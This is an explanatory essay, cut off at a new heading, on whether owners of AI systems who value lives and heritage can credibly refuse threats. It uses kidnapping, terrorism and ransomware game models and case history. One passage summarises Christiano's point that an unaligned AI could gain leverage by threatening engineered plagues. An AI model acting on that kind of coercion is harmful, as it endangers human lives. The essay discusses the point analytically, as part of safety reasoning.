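# Whether AI owners who care about lives and heritage can credibly refuse to give in to threats

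## What it means to refuse threats, and why caring owners are exposed to them

A refusal commitment is a declared policy of conceding nothing to threats, together with whatever its holder does to make the policy hard to abandon. Governments announce such policies to kidnappers and terrorists, and companies announce them to ransomware gangs, which use software to lock a victim's data until the victim pays. People make threats to get something, so a threatener who expects to get nothing has less reason to start. Keeping the policy is harder than announcing it, because if someone tests it, refusing may lead to deaths that a concession could have prevented. Owners of advanced AI systems, meaning the people, companies or states whose orders those systems faithfully carry out, may come to face the same choice. Most of the evidence about refusals comes from kidnapping, terrorism and ransomware,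 so conclusions about AI owners are inferred from other fields.

Suppose a regional government owns a large computing centre full of AI systems. A hostile group seizes control of the pumps and chemical dosing in a city's water supply, demands a tenth of the government's computing power by Friday, and threatens to poison the water if the government refuses. In another version, the group has wired explosives into the storerooms of a museum of unique objects. In both versions the AI systems work properly and will hand over or keep the computing power as the government orders. The group's leverage comes from what the government values. An owner that cared only about the size of its computing centre would not give up computing power to keep a city's water clean, so the group would have had no reason to threaten it. Anything the owner values and the threatener can harm can serve as a hostage, whether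 a person, a place, an object or a body of data.

### Why matching resources may not be enough

An influential argument suggests that owners like this government should do fine in the long run. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals people do not share) controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. He hoped that humans would then end up with at least 99% of the influence over the future. The argument, which he took from Jessica Taylor, divides the humans into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI does. The groups are equally good because of the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an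 analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence that people can decide later how to use. "Stealing" a strategy here means copying it. If an unaligned AI can grow rich by some investment plan, an aligned one can follow the same plan and put the money in its owner's account.

The assumption still influences debates about AI. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humans could slowly lose influence to AI. In a follow-up list of research projects with the same title, Raymond D (2025) put the assumption first among the prominent objections to the paper.

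Christiano himself listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and two of them involve hostages. One, which he called human fragility, is that humans want to stay alive, and an AI that serves them may also need them alive to ask them what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't have this weakness, so it can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. He added that the opposite could also be true, since values held in machines depend on complicated infrastructure. The hostile group in the water case may have data centres of its own to lose.

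The other case is value-sensitive bargaining. Suppose 99% of powerful agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. Christiano wrote that the majority cannot copy this strategy. Presumably this is because a group that already has nearly everything would be threatening to destroy its own holdings. In *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden traced the problem to Taylor's argument, which requires zero-sum games, in which whatever one side loses the others gain. When a reservoir is poisoned, its owner loses and nobody else gains, so Taylor's argument does not cover threats to destroy value.

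Christiano thought people could deal with their fragility, in the extreme, by going into storage and waking up later, though he expected this would almost certainly not be necessary. He had no strong view on the bargaining problem and could imagine it being a big deal. Overall, he thought the assumption is not really true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. He also pointed out that a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad, which matters more for hostages than any point about copying.

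For a state with police and an army, that is probably the best answer to the group at the waterworks. But it works best before the group reaches the pumps, because a rescue after that can kill the hostages. A single owner is also rarely a majority, so a museum or a company depends on others to do the stopping, and they may not value its collection as it does. Rohin Shah, commenting under Christiano's post, agreed that humans with 99% of resources and aligned AI would likely keep their share, provided they were not fighting among themselves. An owner that cannot count on such a coalition has to consider how it will respond to a threat.

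### Threats, warnings and hard bargains

A policy of refusing threats needs a way to recognise them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that bargain on people's behalf, describes a threat as announcing an action that would harm the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. In its example, a rival says she will spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. Threatening to poison a city's water fits the description if the group would gain nothing from the poisoning except the government's concession.

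In a warning, the harm does not depend on whether the speaker wants a concession. An engineer who tells the government that its dosing system will fail unless it pays for repairs is giving a warning, even if she would like the contract. A chip supplier that refuses to sell below twice last year's price is driving a hard bargain, which is neither a threat nor a warning. The government may end up worse off, but the supplier is only declining to give up something of its own. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) includes Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before, although he has only made them a poorer offer.

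Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing a proposal's consequences with a baseline, the situation the target would be in without the proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion contrasts a robber with a salesman. The robber makes a threat because he will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables, whereas people who keep theirs normally come to no harm. The salesman makes an offer because a customer who keeps his money goes without a holiday, as he would have anyway.

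The method runs into trouble when the normal course of events is unjust. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay set the terms of the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day offers to skip the beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the target would prefer. A commitment to refuse threats needs a similar rule. Suppose a gang has cut off the city's water every month for a year and now proposes to leave it running in exchange for computing power. An owner that treated this as an offer would encourage gangs to do the damage first and negotiate later.

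The definition also implies that refusing removes the reason for a harmful act only if the act was meant to win a concession. A sect that wants the museum's statues destroyed because it considers them idols may also demand computing power, but refusing will not save the statues. Real groups often have mixed motives, and the owner may have to guess at the mix from very little evidence.

### Four policies that people confuse

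"We do not give in to threats" can mean at least four things, which differ in practice once an owner has people to keep alive. The table applies each one to the water supply.

| Policy | What the owner will not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Not talking | Exchange messages with the group | Send engineers or police; even hand over the computing power without a word |
| Not paying | Hand over money or computing power | Talk; release a prisoner or cancel a project the group dislikes |
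| Conceding nothing | Give the group anything it demands, of any kind | Talk, stall, bring in bottled water, attempt a rescue, prosecute |
| Not reacting at all | Change any plan because of the threat | Only what it would have done anyway |

A refusal commitment declares a policy of conceding nothing. This is stricter than refusing to pay, which still allows concessions that don't look like payments. If a threatener learns that the government will never transfer computing power but will cancel a project, it can demand a cancellation next time.

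Not talking has a narrow tactical advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer who is known to be unreachable by messages cannot be deterred by learning that the other side has already committed itself. He also noted that if bargainers commit by letter and the letters cross in the post, both sides are bound to incompatible positions and there is no deal. In a hostage case, that means the threatened harm happens. Silence also deprives the owner of news of the hostages and time to find them, and it may keep the refusal from reaching the people it should discourage.

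Not reacting at all would deny a group even the disruption, which is much of the purpose for some. But it would rule out handing out bottled water, evacuating people and posting extra guards at the museum, and it is hard to imagine an elected government keeping to it for a day. The line between talking and conceding is also blurry. A negotiator who sends in food in return for the release of a sick hostage has, on a strict reading, already made a trade. An owner that has not decided beforehand whether this counts as a concession will have to decide during the negotiation.

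### Being believed, and being bound

A refusal is credible when the threatener believes it at the moment of deciding whether to make the threat. An owner can therefore be sincere about refusing and still get no protection from it. The owner can influence the yield probability, which is the threatener's estimate of the chance that the owner will concede once the hostage is held. Slantchev's (2014) *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, makes the matching point about threats, that opponents ignore the ones they do not believe and so do not change their behaviour. The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* quotes Schelling to the same effect.

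Sincerity is also easy to fake. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats are worth making, argues that everyone has an interest in signalling that they will never give in, whatever their actual policy, so a rational threatener should consider only how strong the signal is. A signal is strong if an owner who planned to give in would lose a lot by sending it.

Intending to refuse is different from being bound to refuse. In an example from Schelling, a buyer for whom a house is worth $20,000 announces that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows that he would pay more, so the announcement changes nothing. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he really will walk away, and the seller can see that.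 The forfeit is a penalty for yielding, added to whatever the other side demands. An owner that merely intends to refuse faces no such penalty and may change its mind when it sees the hostage. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a policy that is best to announce beforehand is no longer best to follow when the time comes to act on it.

Slantchev models a crisis in which two sides each choose whether to escalate, and calculates how much a side gains by binding itself. A side that escalates alone gains 1 and the other loses 1. Both lose 5 if both escalate, and nothing changes if neither does. In the equilibrium he treats as the realistic one, each side escalates with probability 20% and has an expected payoff of −0.2. If one side visibly removes its own option of backing down, the other must choose between losing 1 and losing 5, so it gives way and the bound side gains 1. Slantchev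 says this works only if the limit on a side's choices is both observable and irreversible.

Each of those terms raises a problem. On irreversibility, Schelling noticed that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A group holding a water supply could likewise pressure whoever holds the government's forfeit, and not only by offering money. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be impractical.

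The most common way to make a refusal observable is to stake one's reputation on it. The owner announces that it will never give in, so that giving in would damage its reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States' public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. But as Schelling saw, this works only if both the pledge and the outcome are public, so an owner that can give in secretly has staked very little. Slantchev adds that a constraint can be real and still not be believed. In his example, a ruler used to totalitarian government cannot believe that a president is answerable to Congress. An owner that is bound but not believed may be in the worst position, since the group goes ahead with the threat and the owner cannot buy the hostages back.

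Threateners can also bind themselves. Schelling imagines a culture where saying "cross my heart" is absolutely binding, so whoever says it first wins. *Factors of extortion scenarios* doesn't settle who wins even when agents can read each other's source code. The target might be the kind that never gives in, so that nobody threatens it, or the threatener might be the kind that always follows through, so that the target gives in. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that committing an agent never to give in to threats harms the other party, who loses a chance of gain, so owners should expect hostile groups to look for ways around a refusal. An owner can commit first, and more firmly, by handing the decision to an AI agent with fixed instructions.

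### How a refusal breaks

The simplest failure is that the owner gives in. The government in the water case means what it says, but when Friday comes and hospitals report the first poisonings, it transfers the computing power. It may do this through an intermediary and deny it afterwards. That protects its reputation at home, but the group, and probably other groups, still learn that it gave in.

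Even if the owner never gives in, a refusal can also fail because someone else takes the owner's place. An election, a boardroom vote or a coup can put someone in charge who never made the promise, may have opposed it, and loses nothing personally by dropping it. A group making threats can wait for such a change or time its threat to help bring it about.

The public can also force the owner to give in. In Schelling's examples, public pressure instead prevents concessions. Union leaders stir up their members until the leaders could not accept a lower wage even if they wanted to, and governments make statements that rouse a public opinion that permits no concessions. That support is real, but people give it to a principle, before they know who the victims are. Once they know, they may demand that the owner give in. Legislators can then vote for the transfer, or staff with access to the systems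 can make it themselves, while the head of government still thinks that refusing is right. A forfeit that falls only on the head of government does not stop them.

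## When a refusal deters, and why the reason for it fades once hostages are held

Once a group holds hostages, an owner may reasonably give in because it would lose less by paying than by refusing, and an earlier promise to refuse changes neither loss. *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) describes a kidnapping as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family, and economists have since modelled terrorism and ransomware. Applying these models to owners of AI systems assumes that a group demanding computing power weighs its gains and losses much as the attackers in the models do.

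### Selten's kidnapping game

The kidnapper first decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he names a ransom, and the family offers anything from nothing to the full amount. He then releases the hostage for that offer or kills the hostage, and afterwards the police may or may not catch him.

*Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) assigns payoffs to a kidnapper and the hostage's family. Without a kidnapping, both get zero. A kidnapper who escapes with a ransom C gains C, and the family loses C. If the police catch him after he releases the hostage, the family recovers its money and he loses X. If he kills the hostage, he gets no money and the family loses W, the value it places on the hostage's life. He loses Y if he escapes, or Z, which is at least as large as X, if the police catch him.

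With these payoffs, a self-interested kidnapper never kills, because releasing the hostage leaves him better off whatever the family offers. A family that was sure of this could offer nothing and wait. Selten therefore assumed that the kidnapper might kill out of irrational aggression. The chance of this is a(1 − C/D), where C is the family's offer, D is the ransom he demanded, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The chance falls from a when the family offers nothing to zero when it offers the full ransom.

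The family chooses the offer that minimises its expected loss. The kidnapper anticipates this and demands the largest sum that the family will pay in full, which is

D = (a / (1 + a)) × W / (1 − q)

where q is the chance that the police catch him. Suppose that W is 50, a is 1/4 and q is 1/5. He demands 12.5. Paying costs the family 10 on average, because one time in five it gets the money back. Offering nothing also costs it 12.5 on average, since it has a one-in-four chance of losing 50, so it pays. The kidnapper gains 10 on average, minus a fifth of X, and goes ahead unless prison would cost him more than 50. If a were zero, he could demand nothing at all.

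In this game, better policing makes kidnapping less profitable but raises the ransom demanded. Raising q from 1/5 to 1/2 lowers the kidnapper's profit once he allows for prison, but it raises his demand from 12.5 to 20, because the family expects to recover more of what it pays. Iqbal and colleagues let the police try harder after a killing than after a release, which discourages kidnappers without making families more willing to pay. Better policing should also raise demands less when the target is an owner of AI systems, because police can return ransom money but not computing time the group has already used.

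The family in Selten's kidnapping game has no way to commit itself in advance to offering nothing. If it could, and the kidnapper knew this, he would not take a hostage, since he could gain nothing and might lose a lot. Without that commitment, paying 12.5 is the family's sensible choice after the kidnapping.

### A pledge made before anyone knows the hostage

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance never to negotiate with terrorists. In their model, negotiating means conceding, so this is a commitment to refuse the terrorists' demands.

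In the model that Sandler and Arce (2003) describe in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how often an attempt to seize hostages fails. The terrorists then estimate their chances of getting hostages and of getting a concession for them, and attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, or a successful attack followed by either a concession or a refusal.

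The government does not know in advance how much harm a refusal would do, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture. When it pledges not to concede, it is thinking about attacks that the pledge might prevent and about hostages in general. After an attack, the pledge has failed to prevent that attack, and the government knows who the hostages are. If they matter enough, refusing is worse for the government than conceding, and it regrets its pledge. Sandler and Arce mention two governments that went back on such policies. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974, and the Reagan administration bartered arms for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen in 1985 and 1986.

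This makes the pledge time inconsistent. A government that expects further attacks still has some reason to refuse, since future groups may learn what it did, but in a single round that reason is absent. Lapan and Sandler examined reputation in a version of the model with several rounds.

Uncertainty about the hostage's value also explains why a threatener may partly believe a pledge not to concede. If every hostage were worth the same to the government and everyone knew that value, the terrorists could work out whether the government would concede, and the probability of a concession would be either 0 or 1. When the value varies, the government will keep its pledge for some hostages and break it for others, and the terrorists have to estimate how often it will concede.

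According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge never to negotiate works if terrorists believe it, everyone is certain of the payoffs, terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough on protection to stop them from capturing hostages. They consider each condition doubtful in practice. In the master's thesis *Calculating Terror*, Laster (2013) objects that countries that make the pledge and spend vast sums on protection still suffer attacks. Mohr and Schmidt-Mohr (1997) likewise concluded that a commitment not to concede is not necessarily a cure-all. Sandler and Arce think a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment to make it unable to break the pledge.

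### How large the penalty has to be

An example with invented numbers gives a feel for this. Suppose that threatening the regional government in the water case costs a group 2, including the risk of arrest. If the government concedes, the group gets computing power worth 10. If the government refuses, the group loses 1 more in carrying out the threat and getting away. Writing p for the yield probability, the group's average gain is

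10p − (1 − p) − 2 = 11p − 3

so the threat pays when p is above 3/11, or about 0.27. This is the break-even yield probability. A group that expects the government to refuse seven times in ten still comes out ahead.

Suppose the government loses 10 units of value by conceding. The hostage could be anything from a storeroom of duplicates to a city's drinking water, and neither side knows which until the group has taken it. Its value to the government is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50. The group is certain to carry out its threat if the government refuses and to release the hostage if it concedes. The government then concedes whenever the hostage is worth more than 10, which happens 80% of the time. Announcing a policy of refusal doesn't change this, even if the announcement is sincere.

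If yielding carries an added penalty F, the government concedes only when the hostage is worth more than 10 + F, which happens with probability (40 − F)/50. This probability falls below 3/11 when F exceeds about 26.4.

| Penalty for yielding | Chance that the government yields | Group's average gain from a threat | Government's average loss if threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 60% | 3.6 | 16 |
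| 20 | 40% | 1.4 | 21 |
| 30 | 20% | −0.8 | 24 |

The last column counts the hostages lost, the computing power handed over and any penalties. With a penalty of 20, the group still makes the threat, but the government loses 21 on average instead of 9, because it abandons hostages it would otherwise have ransomed and incurs the penalty when it does ransom one. With a penalty of 30, the government would lose even more if threatened, but the group no longer makes the threat. So a penalty too small to deter the group is worse than no penalty. In practice the change would be less abrupt, because groups have different costs and each increase in the penalty would deter a few more.

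An owner that always refuses loses 25 on average each time someone tests it, compared with 9 for an owner that decides case by case. If the owner that decides case by case faces a threat every year, always refusing does better only if it prevents more than 64% of those threats. Whether it would prevent that many is an empirical question, so people who agree on everything else in the example could still disagree about the policy.

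The required penalty also depends on how the group picks its hostage. The figure of 26.4 assumes that the group takes one at random. A group that can choose, and knows what the government cares about, will take the hostage worth 50, and the government will then certainly yield unless the penalty is above 40. Higher stakes also require a larger penalty. If hostages could be worth up to 500, the penalty would have to exceed about 354 even against a group that takes its hostage at random. It is hard to think of a large enough penalty for an owner responsible for a whole city's lives.

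The group can also choose how much to demand, as Selten's kidnapper does. Without a penalty, and if the computing power is worth the same to both sides, it does best by asking for 24.5 instead of 10. The government then gives in about half the time, and the group's average gain rises from 5.8 to 10. The penalty removes nearly all of this advantage, since the penalty needed to stop the group rises only from 26.4 to 26.5 when it sets its own demand.

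Protection can replace part of the penalty. If guards foil half of all attempts, and the group loses only the 2 it has already spent on a foiled attempt, the break-even yield probability rises to 0.45 and the required penalty falls to 17.3. With no penalty, the guards would have to foil about three attempts in four to deter the group. An owner that doubts whether it can bind itself should probably spend more of its money on locks and fences.

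All of this treats the owner as if it were alone, but one ransomware victim's decision to pay can affect others. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies both Selten's and Lapan and Sandler's models to ransomware and concludes that these spillovers call for some outside intervention. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* starts from the same problem, that organisations which pay encourage attacks on others as well as on themselves. Spillovers can also make a refusal useless to the owner that makes it. Suppose that nine owners in ten yield 80% of the time and the tenth never yields, but threateners cannot tell them apart. Threateners will then expect each owner to yield with probability 72%, so the tenth faces as many threats as the others and loses more each time.

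### Doubts about the threat itself

The example assumes that the group would carry out its threat. Selten's kidnapper would do so only if he lost control of himself. Threateners have a commitment problem much like the owner's, because once the owner has refused, carrying out the threat may gain them nothing and lengthen their prison sentence.

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, study commitments in abstract games. They describe a threat as a conditional commitment, such as a kidnapper's promise to free the hostage for a ransom and otherwise cut off another toe. In one of their games, a player who responds sensibly to whatever the other does gets a payoff of 2. If he can bind himself to punish the move he dislikes, the other player avoids that move and he gets 3. If the other player makes the move anyway, carrying out the punishment leaves him with 0 instead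 of 2. The analysis assumes that commitments are absolutely binding, and they suggest that the mere possibility of violation could fatally undermine the commitments' credibility.

Some threats need less credibility because the harm will happen unless the threatener acts to prevent it. In a ransomware attack, the files are already locked, and unlocking them takes effort, sometimes including a customer service department to help victims pay. Cartwright and colleagues include this effort as a cost in their version of Selten's game, so a criminal who gets an offer below it may have no reason to return anything. They also point out that criminals could program the software to destroy files at random, but the researchers knew of no case where anyone had. The explosives at the museum would be similar if they were on a timer that only the group could stop.

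A threatener also has to convince the owner that paying will help. Cartwright and colleagues report that CryptoWall, a family of ransomware, gained a good reputation for returning files, and that the University of Calgary recovered its files after paying $20,000. The owner cares how much a concession improves the hostage's chances, so doubting that the group will carry out its threat has the same effect as doubting that it will keep its promise. In the example, if conceding improves the hostage's chances by only 50 percentage points, either because the group might be bluffing or because it might do the harm anyway, the government concedes only for hostages worth more than 20, or 60% of the time. A penalty of 8.2 is then enough to make threats unprofitable. If conceding improves the hostage's chances by less than 27.5 percentage points, threats are unprofitable even without a penalty.

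So an owner benefits if threateners know that it is sceptical. But scepticism is a weak defence, because a group that expects to be doubted has a reason to do some real harm first, such as poisoning one small reservoir before making its demand or killing one of several hostages.

### Threateners who profit from a refusal

A refusal has much less effect on a group that benefits from being refused, like the sect that wants the museum's statues destroyed. Sandler and Arce note that a fanatical group may attack even when it believes the government's pledge not to give in, because the attack advertises its cause or brings it martyrdom.

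In the example, let the group gain 3 from a refusal instead of losing 1. Its average gain becomes

10p + 3(1 − p) − 2 = 1 + 7p

which is positive for every yield probability, including zero. No penalty for yielding is large enough to stop this group. A smaller appetite for publicity only makes the owner's task harder. A group that gains 1 from a refusal breaks even at a yield probability of 0.11, and the penalty has to exceed 34.4.

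Refusing still helps deter the group that gains 3 even when refused, because it would gain 10 from a concession. Suppose that foiled attempts bring the group no publicity. If the government never yields, guards can stop the threats by foiling more than a third of attempts. If the government yields 80% of the time, they have to foil more than three quarters. A firm refusal therefore makes the group easier to deter by other means. This no longer holds if the group also values a foiled attempt, which Sandler and Arce think is possible for martyrs.

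Laster builds on a game by the economist Heinrich Nax in which some terrorists are "kidnappers", who take hostages only if they expect a concession, and others are "killers", who always take hostages and kill them even if the government concedes. One type of government wants to bargain with kidnappers but not with killers. If the regional government thinks that half of these groups are killers, a concession improves the hostage's chances only half as much as it would with a known kidnapper, and the earlier calculation for a government with doubts applies. The presence of killers therefore makes it easier to refuse kidnappers too, but hostages whom a payment would have saved then die.

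A single group may also contain both moderates and hardliners. In another model by Sandler and Arce, a government makes one offer to a group that may consist of either. Moderates accept a modest concession, while hardliners prefer violence unless they get everything. The government finds the modest offer worthwhile when it thinks hardliners are sufficiently unlikely. If it has misjudged, the moderates stop and the more violent members remain. An owner that hands over half the computing power to try to split a hostile group takes the same risk.

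### Yielding at random

An owner who always refuses will lose the hostage whenever a threat comes anyway, whether because the group misjudged the owner or because it wanted the publicity. The owner could instead yield at random, keeping the probability below the break-even point at which threats become worthwhile. This would save some hostages without encouraging more threats.

The same idea works in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, with a rejection leaving both with nothing. Someone who considers an even split fair could accept an offer of $4 with a probability slightly under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted and so averages slightly under $5, less than an even split would bring. This removes the incentive to make unfair offers, while most offers that are only slightly unfair still end in a deal.

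In the water example, the government would concede at random, slightly less than 27% of the time. The probability of conceding should fall as the demand rises. For a demand worth B to the group, the break-even probability is 3/(B + 1), which is 14% for a demand of 20 and 3% for a demand of 100. When a threat of the original size comes anyway, the government loses about 21 on average, compared with 25 if it always refuses.

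The government could reduce its loss further, to about 16, by conceding only for the most valuable 27% of hostages. This policy is more natural, and a penalty for yielding produces roughly the same one. But a group that can choose its hostage will choose from that 27% and get what it wants every time, whereas it gains nothing by choosing a more valuable hostage if the government concedes at random.

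To set the odds of yielding, an owner needs to know something about the group's costs. If making the threat costs the group 1 instead of 2, and a refusal costs it 0.5 instead of 1, the break-even yield probability is 14%, and a government that yields 25% of the time makes threats worthwhile for the group. An owner that knows very little about who might threaten it has to set the odds close to zero, and then it might as well refuse outright.

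Yielding at random also doesn't solve the credibility problem. Suppose the roll of the die calls for refusal, but the hostage is worth 45 and the government would lose 10 by conceding. The government then has the same reason to ignore the roll as it had to break a flat promise to refuse. If nothing holds it to the result, it will concede 80% of the time, and threateners will know this.

In the example, the random rule needs a stronger commitment than outright refusal. A government that has promised never to yield can break its promise in up to 27% of cases before threats become worthwhile, which is why a penalty of 26.4 is enough. A government that yields 25% of the time by design is already close to that limit. It can break its rule in only about 3% of the cases in which the die roll requires refusal, and the penalty for doing so has to exceed 38.5. If it yields 10% of the time by design,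 the penalty still has to exceed 30.4.

Outsiders would also find a random rule harder to check than a flat refusal. A single payment proves that an owner with a flat refusal has broken its word, but an owner with a random rule might have paid because the draw required it or because it gave in to pressure. Three payments in a row would be fairly strong evidence that the owner was not following its rule, since they would happen once in 64 times under a 25% rule and about half the time if it habitually paid in 80% of cases. To be believed before it had paid three times, the owner would have to make the draw in public, using a method that neither it nor the group could influence, and visibly follow the result.

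## Public pressure and the pull of known victims

The calculations in the previous section gave each hostage a fixed value, which the owner learned at capture. In real cases, refusing usually keeps getting harder after that, as the public gets to know the hostages. Nearly all the evidence comes from elected governments facing kidnappers and hijackers, so it applies most directly to governments that own AI.

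### How the cost of refusing rises

Suppose the group at the waterworks also holds the eleven people on the night shift. On the first day, the regional government knows little more than that eleven people are missing. By the second day, the newspapers have their names and photographs, and readers know that one of them is getting married in the spring. The families find each other, choose someone to speak for them and ask to see the head of government, who can hardly say no. Reporters start to count the days, as Walter Cronkite did during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, when Iranian militants held 52 Americans for 444 days. Cronkite ended his CBS news programme each night with the number of days.

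By then most people see the refusal as a decision about eleven hostages they could name. If the hostages die, their families will say who could have saved them. The refusal may also protect other people by discouraging the next group, but those people don't know they might be future victims, so they cannot march or give interviews. This imbalance in public pressure would exist even if everybody valued all lives equally.

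Hostage cases also get more attention than most foreign news. Gilbert and Prather (2026), in *Who supports hostage recovery*, cite a September 2014 poll in which 94% of Americans had heard about the kidnapping and beheading of the journalist James Foley, a higher share than for any other news event the pollsters had asked about in five years. They add that the public tends to pay more attention to one named captive than to a large group, and that families' campaigns rely on this.

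In the invented example, the government conceded whenever the hostage was worth more than 10 plus the penalty for yielding. Public pressure makes refusing worse for the government, so it cancels the penalty unit for unit. If pressure makes every refusal worse by 10, the penalty needed to deter the group rises from 26.4 to 36.4. Pressure that builds slowly also gives the group a reason to wait. A penalty of 30 is enough on the day of capture, but if pressure adds 1 a week, the probability of yielding passes the break-even point in the fourth week. Waiting is also a burden for the group, which must feed and guard its captives and may be found. A group at a waterworks ringed by police could not last long, but one with a hideout in a jungle or a tunnel may be able to wait for years.

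### Experiments on known and unknown victims

Many people explain all this by a quirk of sympathy. Schelling (1968), in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Many people would send small change to save her. But if people read that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will get worse and slightly more patients will die, few will grieve or send money. Psychologists call the hospital patients statistical victims, because nobody can say which of them will die. They call the stronger response to the girl the identifiable victim effect.

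The girl differs from the patients in many ways, including that readers know her age. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to vary only whether chance had already picked the victim. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, and half of the students then drew a card that made them lose it. Each student who kept the money could give some of it to one of the losers, known only by a number. Some drew the loser's number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after. Those who drew it before gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it after gave $2.12. About the same share of each group gave something, so the difference was in how much the givers gave.

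They then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate part of a $5 fee towards a house for a needy family. People gave $2.93 on average when the letter said that the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 when it said that the charity would choose from the same list. Neither letter identified the family. The difference in donations only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

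The comparison is close to what happens in a kidnapping, because the capture settles who the hostage is even before anyone learns the name.

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people $5 each for an unrelated survey, then asked them to donate to Save the Children. People who saw a picture and short description of one girl gave $2.83 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Others first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 on average to the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics. If this held for hostage decisions, an owner could weaken the pull of a known victim by warning its staff about it, though the warning would not make them care more about future victims.

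The finding may well not hold. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, in which Maier and colleagues found no effect. Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) had pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found only a weak average effect, with a correlation of 0.05. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those experiments and allowed for journals' preference for positive results, almost no effect remained.

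Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) ran five studies with 7,996 people for *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*. Adding a child's picture, or her name and story, made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more. In one study, people offered less after reading a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer than after reading about a hospital's work.

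These later samples are much larger, so a name and a photograph probably do little to increase small donations to strangers. Neither Maier and colleagues nor Moche and colleagues retested whether people respond differently to a victim already selected at random than to one about to be selected, which is the comparison closest to a kidnapping. Moche and colleagues also used hypothetical donations, and someone who feels more but gives no more might still sign a petition or change a vote. Still, an explanation of why refusals weaken should rest mainly on families, reporters and leaders, whose influence does not depend on this effect.

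### Japan's decision at Dhaka

On 28 September 1977, five armed members of the Japanese Red Army, a small far-left group, hijacked a Japan Air Lines flight shortly after it left Bombay and made the crew fly to Dhaka. According to the Aviation Safety Network, they demanded $6 million and the release of nine imprisoned members. A.G. Mahmud, who headed Bangladesh's air force, negotiated with them from the control tower. He later told The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, that a plan to drug the hijackers' food failed because they did not eat it. He then drew out the talks to give Tokyo time and wear the hijackers down. The hijackers released five sick passengers, and four more on the third day.

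On 1 October Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda accepted the demands, saying that "human life outweighs the earth". A Japanese vice-minister flew to Dhaka with the money and six of the prisoners. The other three had chosen to stay in Japan. The hijackers released most of the passengers and flew on with their comrades. NZPA's *Hijackers release 10 more hostages*, a press report from that week, reports that they freed ten more people in Damascus and left with twelve passengers and seven crew. They gave up the last hostages in Algeria, and every passenger survived.

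Three days was too short for anyone to organise a campaign. Fukuda also had no firm policy of refusal to abandon, because Japan had freed five prisoners in 1975 after the same group took hostages in Kuala Lumpur. Japanese authorities later identified men freed then among the Dhaka hijackers. Dhaka therefore shows how a government acted when it had no commitment to refuse and a planeload of people might die within days. Taken literally, Fukuda's sentence means that no demand is too large to meet.

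Japan's justice minister resigned over the decision. Japan and its allies then tried to make hijacking harder to get away with. At their summit in Bonn in July 1978, the leaders of seven large economies declared that they would stop flights to countries that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers. *Press Release on Air-Hijacking* (1979), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows Prime Minister Masayoshi Ohira returning to that declaration as chairman of the next year's summit. Measures like this make threats riskier for the people who make them, without requiring any leader to let hostages die.

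### Israel's prisoners and hostages

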